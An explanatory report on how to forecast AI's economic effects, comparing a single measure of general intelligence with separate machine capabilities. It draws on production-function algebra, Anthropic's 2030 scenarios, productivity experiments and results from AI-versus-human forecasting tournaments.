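# One general intelligence or several machine capabilities: how to forecast AI's economic effects

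## What is being forecast, and what it means to split intelligence up

Forecasts of AI's economic effects are estimates of how much AI will change output, pay and employment. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found published figures for AI's addition to annual growth that ranged from 0.1% to 30%. The spread comes partly from disagreement about facts and partly from how forecasters describe AI, a choice they often make without comment. They can treat it as a single quantity, general intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of problem, or as a bundle of separate capabilities, each with its own rate of progress and its own effect on the economy.

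### The puzzle of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two months earlier OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

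The economic statistics are much less dramatic. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, points out that long-distance trucking employs slightly more Americans than it did a decade ago. Output per hour worked in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose 5.0% among nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that this was because people left the labour force.

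"Little has changed" needs some qualifying. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and GDP grew at 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That GDP growth is well above the 3.1% average since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). But one quarter is weak evidence. GDP had grown at only 2.2% in the quarter before, and the first estimate of third-quarter productivity growth was 3.6%.

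In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom in data centre construction. In the simulation, the boom by itself raised US GDP by about 0.3%. With the accompanying rise in share prices included, it raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by roughly 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small because about three quarters of the extra equipment and construction is imported, and imports do not add to GDP. The simulation estimates the effects of spending on AI and leaves out any work that AI does better or more cheaply than people did. Furman thinks those productivity gains have begun but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect on productivity small so far, and attribute most of the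 recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

Timing explains some of the gap. The third quarter ended in September, before the Riemann proof, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The forecasters disagree about whether the rest of the gap is also due to delay or is a sign that mathematical brilliance is the wrong thing to extrapolate from.

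### Five things a forecast can be about

The output level is how much an economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is how fast that level rises. A technology that lifts output by 10% over five years and then has no further effect adds about 1.9 percentage points to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, and over a few decades it raises output far more than almost any level effect.

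Even careful comparisons mix ten-year totals with yearly rates, which understates how far apart the forecasts are. Shenk compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's projection of a 0.71% rise in US productivity over ten years with the economist Anton Korinek's scenarios, which reach 18% GDP growth a year, and describes the difference as 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07% a year, so the ratio is above 200 even after subtracting two points of ordinary growth from Korinek's. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, mix the same kinds of number when they compare a gain of under 2% in US GDP over a decade with world growth of more than 30% a year.

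The other three quantities are wages, employment and firm size, and any of them can stay the same while output changes. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US nonfarm output rose 2.6% and hours worked rose 0.2%. Real hourly compensation, which is pay and benefits after inflation, rose 0.7%, less than a third as fast as productivity. Labour's share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have had little to do with these figures, but they show how loosely the quantities are linked. Forecasters' scenarios also let them diverge. The economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) describes a set published by Anthropic, in which the most extreme scenario combines 15.4% annual growth with 12% unemployment.

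Firm size gets less attention. Suppose cheap AI managers let one company run four hundred restaurants as easily as forty. Firms would grow and small owners would sell their businesses, but the country would eat about as many meals as before and perhaps employ about as many cooks. A forecast of GDP alone would not show this change.

### Four ways of describing AI

Take a system that reads chest X-rays in a hospital.

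A forecaster who treats AI as one quantity measures how generally intelligent the underlying model is, and expects progress in radiology, law and accounting to follow as that number rises. This is the simplest description, since it needs only one curve. Its critics doubt that the curve can keep rising forever. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes, thinks of intelligence as an efficiency with a maximum that people may already be near, rather than as an "unbounded scalar stat, like height".

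Someone who counts machine properties, meaning traits other than problem-solving skill, asks different questions, such as how many films the system reads in an hour, how many copies the hospital can afford to run, and whether each copy has the patient's earlier films for comparison. Smith argues that such properties could raise productivity a great deal even if machines never become much cleverer than people.

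Another approach starts with a list of cognitive abilities from human psychology, such as verbal comprehension, deductive reasoning and visual perception. The forecaster rates the machine on each ability, then looks for occupations that depend heavily on the ones where it rates well. Radiology would be rated highly exposed because so much of it is visual.

The last description starts with tasks, which are units of work within a job or production process, done by a person or a machine. A radiologist's tasks include reading films, talking to surgeons, deciding which scan to order and carrying out procedures by hand. A forecaster who counts tasks asks which of them a machine can do, what those tasks cost now, and how much the remaining tasks slow the rest of the work.

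In practice people combine these. According to Shenk, Acemoglu sorts tasks into easy ones, which have clear measures of success, and hard ones, which depend on context, and expects AI to stay mostly on the easy side. Korinek sees a continuous range of difficulty that AI systems climb as they scale. Both count tasks, but Korinek also needs something very like a single measure of ability to say how far up the range AI systems have got, so the argument over whether intelligence is a single quantity applies to his task-based forecast too.

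### The machine properties

There are five, and each can change while problem-solving skill stays the same.

- Speed is how much work one copy does per hour of clock time. A translation program that gets through a 300-page manual in a coffee break is fast, whether or not a human translator would have written better sentences.
- Memory covers how much a system can hold in view at once and how much it keeps from one job to the next. A tax assistant may take in a family's whole year of receipts together, yet have no trace of them when the family comes back the following spring.
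- Replication means running more copies of the same system at the cost of the computing power they use. On the night a storm grounds its flights, an airline can start ten thousand copies of its booking assistant and shut them down by morning.
- Sensing is taking in data about the world directly, through cameras, instruments and records. A camera above a supermarket shelf that sends pictures to the stock system is an ordinary case.
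- Embodiment is control of a machine that acts on physical things, such as a driverless taxi or a robot vacuum cleaner. The computer need not be inside it. Smith imagines a robot the size of an ant under the control of a data centre the size of a football field.

Coordination, or how well agents work together, is a trait of a group rather than a single system. It still belongs next to replication because it determines whether output per agent rises or falls as the group grows.

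### Two inputs and a bottleneck

A little algebra shows why the choice of description matters. A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest one that can express the dispute has two inputs, intelligence *I* and physical capacity *P* (machines, buildings, vehicles, working hands), each with a weight of one half:

Y = (½·I^ρ + ½·P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

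Here Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical capacity, firms that minimise their costs raise the ratio of *I* to *P* by σ%. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is the square root of the product *IP*.

Start with both inputs at 1, so that output is 1. Then hold *P* at 1 and raise *I*.

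| Elasticity σ | Output when P = 1 | I = 10 | I = 100 | I without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 2 ÷ (1/I + 1) | 2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.82 | 2 ÷ 1.01 = 1.98 | approaches 2 |
| 1 (ρ → 0) | √I | √10 = 3.16 | √100 = 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 (ρ = 0.5) | (½√I + ½)² | (1.581 + 0.5)² = 4.33 | (5 + 0.5)² = 30.25 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold rise in intelligence less than doubles output, and no further rise can double it. Physical capacity has become a bottleneck, an input that limits total output because more of the other input cannot replace it. When *I* is 10, doubling intelligence again raises output from 1.82 to 1.90, while doubling physical capacity raises it to 3.33. The marginal return to intelligence, meaning the extra output from slightly more of it with everything else fixed, is close to zero, although intelligence is no less useful in the ordinary sense. Coey (2026),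 in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' belief in "weak links" of this kind.

Knowing only that the elasticity is below one narrows the forecast very little. At 0.8 the ceiling is 16 rather than 2, so a modest disagreement about a number nobody has measured well for AI becomes an eightfold disagreement about the long run.

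The same formula also shows that output can grow while income from intelligence falls. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, intelligence takes half of all income at the start. After the tenfold rise, its share is 9% at an elasticity of 0.5, still half at 1, and 76% at 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, total income from intelligence falls by two thirds while the economy grows by 82%. Coyle makes the historical version of this argument, pointing out that electricity generation underlies nearly everything in the British economy but is only about 2% of its GDP.

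The table can't be applied directly to 2026. Even the pessimistic row has output up by 82%, and nothing like that has happened. One reason is that *I* stands for the intelligence that firms put to use, which is far below what the best models could supply. Another is that nobody has a natural unit for *I*, so "tenfold" is an assumption. The formula also holds *P* fixed. If AI helps to build robots and factories, *P* rises too, and a tenfold rise in both inputs gives ten times the output at any elasticity. Economists have developed the split between intelligence and physical work into a fuller model, the intelligence-saturation model, but even in this simpler one the result depends on how fast *P* can grow, which is disputed.

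### When a capability deserves its own line

Each extra line in a forecast needs its own data and adds its own errors, so there should be a reason to include it. The three tests below are original to this report.

1. The capability improves on its own trend. If robots' dexterity always rose in step with models' scores in mathematics, a forecaster could read the one off the other.
2. It moves a different economic quantity. A capability that mainly changes firm size will not show up properly in a forecast that converts everything into GDP.
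3. More of another capability cannot replace it. In the formula above, this means a low elasticity between the two.

A capability that shares its trend with general intelligence needs no separate curve, even if it is a severe bottleneck, because the bottleneck loosens on the same schedule as everything else. A capability with its own trend can still go into a common total if it has close substitutes. Leaving out a capability that lags behind the others and has no substitute is dangerous, because the forecast's error will grow each year. If that capability also affects wages or employment instead of output, the forecast will be wrong about the kind of effect as well as its size.

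Whether a forecast needs to separate speed from replication can depend on the work. If an accounting office has a thousand unrelated invoices, ten copies of a system will finish them about as soon as one copy that runs ten times as fast, so a forecaster can treat speed and the number of copies as one quantity. In a long calculation where each step needs the result of the step before, nine of the ten copies have nothing to do, so the forecaster has to track speed separately.

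## The case for one measure of general intelligence

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared dozens of existing definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Forecasters who derive AI's economic effects from a single quantity usually mean something close to this. Under this definition, an agent's intelligence depends only on its results across as many kinds of problem as possible, not on what it is made of or which talents it uses.

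Legg and Hutter also wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits gets 1/1,024. Simple environments therefore count the most, and a program that can only play chess gets a very low score.

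Nobody can calculate this sum, since no procedure finds K for every environment, but the score has a maximum because rewards and weights are both bounded. Someone can therefore treat intelligence as one quantity and still agree with Chollet that it cannot rise forever. The formula also leaves out speed and the number of copies. An agent that takes a century over each move can score as well as one that takes a second, and running a million copies of it doesn't change the score. A forecast has to account for speed and replication separately.

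### A worker that can learn any job

Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, and the people they displaced moved to work that machines could not do. A system that can learn any job can also learn the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Adding such a system to the economy is more like adding workers than inventing a better loom, so a forecaster has less need to ask which tasks it does.

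Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, argues that training in economics makes this possibility hard to see. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objects that the words "labour" and "capital" tie a superficial difference, whether a worker is flesh and blood, to assumptions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would break. By AGI he means a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. Factories would produce it, as they produce capital, but it would find its own work, as labour does.

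Byrnes's economic argument is an analogy with population. When a country's population grows through births or immigration, demand and output rise for nearly every product. Most products also get cheaper, because producers gain experience, work at larger scale and do more research. In the discussion under the Alignment Forum copy of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes suggests replacing "humans" with "AGIs" throughout that account.

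One reader answered that people also consume, and asked who would buy what the AIs made. Byrnes replied that spending on ambitious projects supports an economy just as spending on films and cars does, and gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who puts about $2 billion a year into his rocket company. That seems right for total output, which includes rockets as well as restaurant meals. But we can't infer much about wages from it, since an economy could grow very fast on projects that need hardly any people.

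Another commenter, a professor of economics, agreed that the line between labour and capital is in the wrong place. He would separate physical work from information processing, whether people or machines do them. This amendment fits the argument, but it still leaves two inputs, the *I* and *P* of the formula. It is easier to combine human and machine thought into one quantity than to combine thought with physical work.

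### Getting hands

Proponents reply that a general learner can acquire what it lacks. If it has no body, it can hire and direct people, operate existing machines, and meanwhile design better ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects roughly this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that AI systems without bodies could take control of existing robots, speed up robotics research or build their own fleet of robots. He doubts that physical presence is always necessary, since people already act on behalf of others they have never met. Byrnes's definition of AGI includes the ability to use an unfamiliar robot after very little practice.

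If this is right, the need for embodiment only delays AI's economic effects, and a long-term forecast doesn't need a separate curve for it, because enough general intelligence will eventually lead to capable robots.

The routes affect output differently, though. A system that directs people better gets more from existing workers but does not add any. In the two-input formula, this raises *P* only by a limited amount, so a low elasticity of substitution still caps output. Only building machines raises *P* without such a limit, and how quickly AI could get robots built at scale is disputed. A two-year delay would hardly affect a forecast for 2040, but a fifteen-year delay would make it badly wrong.

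Byrnes is optimistic about delays, arguing that when a component runs short and the product is profitable, people or AGIs will redesign the product to do without it. He adds that AGI needs no rare material, since brains compute at human level on sugar, water and oxygen. A commenter agreed that the problems could be solved but objected that the slowest factor sets the pace, and that redesigning a large part of the AI industry would involve many sequential steps.

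### One line to extrapolate

A single measure also has a practical advantage, which is that a forecast based on one trend can fail clearly and early. A forecaster who tracks intelligence and all five machine properties needs six trends and up to fifteen elasticities of substitution between them. With that many adjustable numbers, the forecaster can make the model fit almost any outcome afterwards.

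Amodei bases his case for the trend on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. He says that as developers add computing power and training tasks, systems improve predictably at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". If the trend continues, which he grants is not certain, he expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. His argument depends on skills improving together, which researchers can test by comparing scores across benchmarks.

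Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from a research group that studies AI trends, comes close to a forecast with one input. Investment buys effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute determines the share of labour tasks that AI can automate and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into investment. *GATE* acknowledges that, for simplicity, it reduces progress in algorithms to a single dimension and leaves out the supply of data. It also automates tasks by one simple rule that doesn't account for whether manual tasks are harder to automate than cognitive ones.

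A single trend in AI ability is easier to check only if the relationship between ability and economic output is also stable. 2026 is a difficult case for this view, because AI succeeded in mathematics while productivity growth was fairly ordinary. Defenders of the view can point to slow adoption, and probably should, but then they have to forecast adoption as well as ability. Anton Korinek, the economist whose scenarios included 18% growth, now leads work on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic. He told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is.

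### Sectors together, and growth above 10%

If one ability underlies law, accounting and radiology, AI should become good enough for all of them at about the same time. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha summarises Amodei's argument that tractors changed farming and assembly lines changed manufacturing, but AI is aimed at cognition in general. Displaced workers would then have fewer unaffected sectors to move into.

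The growth prediction rests on replicating inputs: an economy that doubles all its inputs about every seven years grows by 10% a year, even if none of them gets any better. The human workforce cannot double that quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the US labour force grows by a third of a percent a year, so it would take about two centuries to double. If AI systems can do any job, including making chips and machines, the workforce could grow as fast as factories can produce it. The 10% figure therefore depends on the argument about AI acquiring hands as well as on its intelligence.

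Weekly Digest's summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) quotes Amodei describing a world where GDP grows by 10–20% a year and single individuals hold appreciable fractions of it. The quoted line gives no date or probability. According to the same summary, he puts the displacement of half of entry-level white-collar jobs one to five years away. Anthropic (2026) is more guarded in its *Economic Policy Framework*, saying that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor", with growth on a scale the modern world has not seen.

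These forecasts all come from one company and its employees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also disagree about the present. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, found no material rise in US unemployment from AI, which is in tension with Amodei's warnings.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026 Korinek, McCrory and three co-authors at the Anthropic Institute published the most detailed attempt so far to turn such expectations into economic quantities. Their model covers the US economy up to the start of 2030, and they present the results as scenarios without assigning probabilities. In the model, AI can take over or assist with tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62.4% of workers, but it does not directly affect other occupations.

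| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
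| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

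In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and does 60% of the work on them, so it performs 30% of the economy's labour tasks. The gain on each is 0.80, measured as a logarithm. Labour earns 60% of income, so productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about 14%. The model's full solution gives 13.4%. Higher returns then attract investment, the capital stock grows to 56% above its no-AI level, and GDP ends up 32% higher.

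Workers get almost none of this. Total labour income is 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% from mid-2026, and the unemployment figure depends heavily on how hard it is for people who lose those jobs to find others. Korinek and colleagues use a factor for how effective job searches are outside one's own group of occupations. It is 0.17 in the modest scenario, which they estimate from normal times, and they assume 0.04 in the extreme scenario.

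The scenarios need five sets of assumptions about AI in production, listed in the table, and two about the job market, so they don't treat capability as a single path. To a first approximation, the product of the first three determines the rise in productivity, so the model does contain something like a single measure. But that measure combines what AI can do with how widely people use it, and it isn't enough to determine wages.

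The same AI, used equally widely, can produce a smaller economy with better-paid workers if the assumptions about displaced workers and new tasks change. A calculation with the model's approximate formulas keeps the extreme scenario's figures for tasks affected, use and productivity gain, but replaces those two assumptions with the modest ones. With everyone employed, GDP is then about 26% above its no-AI level instead of 41%, and the average wage is about 21% higher instead of 14%. (The published 32% for GDP is lower than 41% partly because it allows for unemployment.)

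The treatment of manual work also conflicts with the one-measure view. Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid advances in robotics, and largely for that reason stop at 2030. In their scenario, electricians and builders become scarce compared with office workers, so their wages rise by a third while wages for cognitive work fall. This is nearly the opposite of effects arriving everywhere together. But because the model assumes slow progress in robotics, the result is not evidence against Byrnes, who expects AI to learn to use robots quickly. The scenario still passes 10% growth without additional robots, which is more than its critics might expect from office work alone.

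Some of the 15% growth comes from AI spreading to more cognitive tasks. That part is a level effect, which would end once AI had spread to all of them. Growth could stay that high only if the gain on each task kept rising or AI moved into physical work.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the company's summary for general readers, says that AI systems that improve themselves would probably drive the extreme scenario. But in the model itself, faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues include any self-improvement of AI in the assumed gain per task. Their paper works out the effects of a rise in capability, but not how likely that rise is.

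They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. To measure expected capability, they counted how many of the tasks each person expected by 2030. This count puts ability on a single scale, much as the one-measure view does. The median answers imply a GDP gain of about 8%, close to the substantial scenario. On the hardest task, a Nobel-level discovery, 39% expected AI to succeed by 2030 and 40% said it never would.

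Present statistics cannot show which scenario is right, because all three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and did a tenth of the work on them. Nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027. A better test at this stage is to give people models of different strength and measure how much work each person gets done.

### What stronger models do for professionals

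Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments of this kind. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. He gave each of them one of thirteen language models or, in the control group, no AI. They completed 1,800 short tasks, which experienced translators graded. Access to a model cut the average time per task from about ten minutes to seven. Among people with a model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it cut the time by 12.3%, raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. Slower translators saved more time (21.1%) than faster ones (4.9%).

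This is good evidence for the one-measure view, though from only one occupation. A number that describes the model's training, and includes nothing about translation, predicted how much a translator could earn.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), had less clear results. It assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of thirteen models or to a control group. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and a good grade doubled the pay. Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Each year later that a model was released cut the time per task by a further 8%. The estimated saving from a tenfold increase in training compute was about 6%, but a result of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31). Release date was a better predictor, perhaps because it also captures improvements in algorithms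 and data.

The gain from AI depended heavily on the type of task. On analysis and writing, AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants used a text chatbot with little access to tools, so the gap reflects the interface of the time more than what agents can do in late 2026. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about applying one rate of progress to all office work.

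Merali also had experts grade the work that models did alone on the analytical tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute added about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But people who worked with a model scored about 4.3, regardless of which model they used. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse.

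So the economic effect of greater ability depends on whether a person or the AI has final control over the work. If task time falls by 8% a year, it takes more than eight years to halve. Merali's extrapolation gives about 20% more US productivity over a decade, or under 2% a year, far below the growth rates that Amodei describes. But that calculation assumes that people keep using AI as an assistant, while the one-measure view is mainly about AI that replaces them. Merali's grades for unaided models suggest that firms could get much better work by removing the human, at least on short, self-contained tasks. His experiments cannot show whether the same is true of projects that last for weeks.

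### Amodei's list

Amodei's writing is hard to cite in support of a single measure, because his description of advanced AI has several parts. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines "powerful AI", and *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition. Such an AI surpasses a Nobel Prize winner in "pure intelligence" across most relevant fields. It can use every interface open to a person who works remotely, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase in which the number of copies and the computing resources matter as much as the intelligence.

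In the earlier essay, Amodei also asks how much additional intelligence is worth. He uses the economists' idea of marginal returns and names the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, human institutions and the laws of physics as other factors that the effects of intelligence depend on. In a footnote, he expects AI to help create still more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". A reader quotes the footnote in the discussion of *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace* and objects that Amodei has given no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans, and that radically smarter, faster and more numerous systems would be a different case. But Amodei says that other factors will hold back the effects of progress, not that progress will stop. For example,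 a higher score on Legg and Hutter's scale would not speed up a clinical trial.

Defenders of a single measure can accept the whole list and reply that its items arrive together. Amodei's definition supports them. The computers that trained a model can run it afterwards, so a developer with one genius-level model can almost immediately have millions of copies, all running fast. A forecaster would then need to predict only when the intelligence will arrive.

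The other items may not arrive at the same time. Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* judges the use of digital tools to be well advanced and superhuman speed to be already real in some domains. It rates ability beyond top humans, long autonomous work and the coordination of many copies as significant obstacles. AI's mathematical results in 2026 weaken the assessment of ability, at least in that field. They do little to change the assessment of coordination, since skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee that a million copies can run a company together.

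Even traits with a common source can grow at different rates. In *GATE*, training and running models draw on the same stock of effective compute. A developer with a fixed number of chips must therefore choose between training a smarter model and running more copies of its current one, and a forecaster cannot predict that choice from a curve for intelligence alone.

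## The case for counting machine properties separately

In July 2026 Noah Smith argued for counting machine properties separately because AI combines human-style reasoning with what computers have always done well. He granted the sceptics' main point, that individual problem-solving may have a ceiling and people may already be near it.

### Smith's argument

Smith starts from the contrast between AI's results in mathematics and the ordinary economic statistics. One explanation is friction, such as slow adoption and bad governance. Another is that intelligence has diminishing returns, so superintelligent machines will never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Smith doesn't know whether the second explanation is right, but he assumes it is for the sake of argument and asks what a machine no wiser than a very able person could do that the person could not.

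Smith gives three answers. An economy can build more AI workers by reinvesting part of its output, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. With cameras and sensors in a plant, AI could capture tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down, which could help weaker firms catch up with the best ones. AI might also exploit regularities too complex for anyone to state, which he calls "cloud laws", as language models already do with human speech.

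Smith expects more machinery per worker but not unlimited output, and he grants that physical tasks will need robots. He gives no growth rates, which makes his view harder to test than Amodei's.

The third answer also fits badly with the other two. When Smith explains why intelligence might have a ceiling, he treats it as the ability to extract information from data. By that definition, a machine that finds patterns no person could find is more intelligent, because it extracts more information from the same data. Smith partly concedes this when he says Chollet is wrong if such patterns turn out to be common. The first two answers work even if there is a ceiling, but the third is a reason to doubt that people are near it.

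### Three versions of the ceiling

Chollet places the ceiling on learning, because in 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. If no learner could work out a puzzle's rule from fewer than ten examples, and a bright person needs twelve, a perfect learner would need only two fewer than that person. Chollet compares further progress to making a ball rounder.

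In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the task itself, and that people already perform close to that limit.

A formula makes this precise. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Suppose the available evidence supports a probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*. The expected score is

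(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Better reasoning can reduce only the first term. If the evidence supports 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22, and perfect reasoning would reduce it to 0.21.

But *p* depends on what evidence the forecaster has. Suppose that extra records would divide these cases into two equal groups, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 50%. The average is still 70%, but the second term falls to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. In this invented example, reading more records helps four times as much as reasoning perfectly about the old ones. So irreducible error limits what intelligence can add, but better sensing and memory can still improve the forecast.

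Chaos is harder to overcome. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially until they make the prediction useless. Smith takes this version of the argument partly from the investor Clifford Sosin, who thinks a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but produces no new facts. If an error doubles every day, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches one unit, then measuring to a thousandth of a unit gives about ten days of useful forecasts. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to a millionth of a unit, only doubles that to about twenty days.

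Randomness and chaos do not limit mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. AI's success there is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already treat chess as an exception. But it gives some reason to doubt their claim that such exceptions are few.

### How AI forecasters stand in late 2026

As a test, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They set no deadline, and said they were unsure how much allowance to make for small human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

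The closest match to their terms is a series of tournaments in which the forecasting website Metaculus pits the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. In the season that Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers, the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts or discussion. Metaculus combined each side's answers into a team forecast. When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals', so zero is a tie.

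*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season in which Metaculus compared bots with professionals. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a fraction of the probability the professionals gave it.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
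| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, the professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

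The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected that AI would match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, but the overall results fit a tie better than a lead.

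This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical adjustments to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas its forecasters normally work in teams. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entrants in *The Copier Line* and found none that reliably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so on this measure people have not shown that they can beat the market either.

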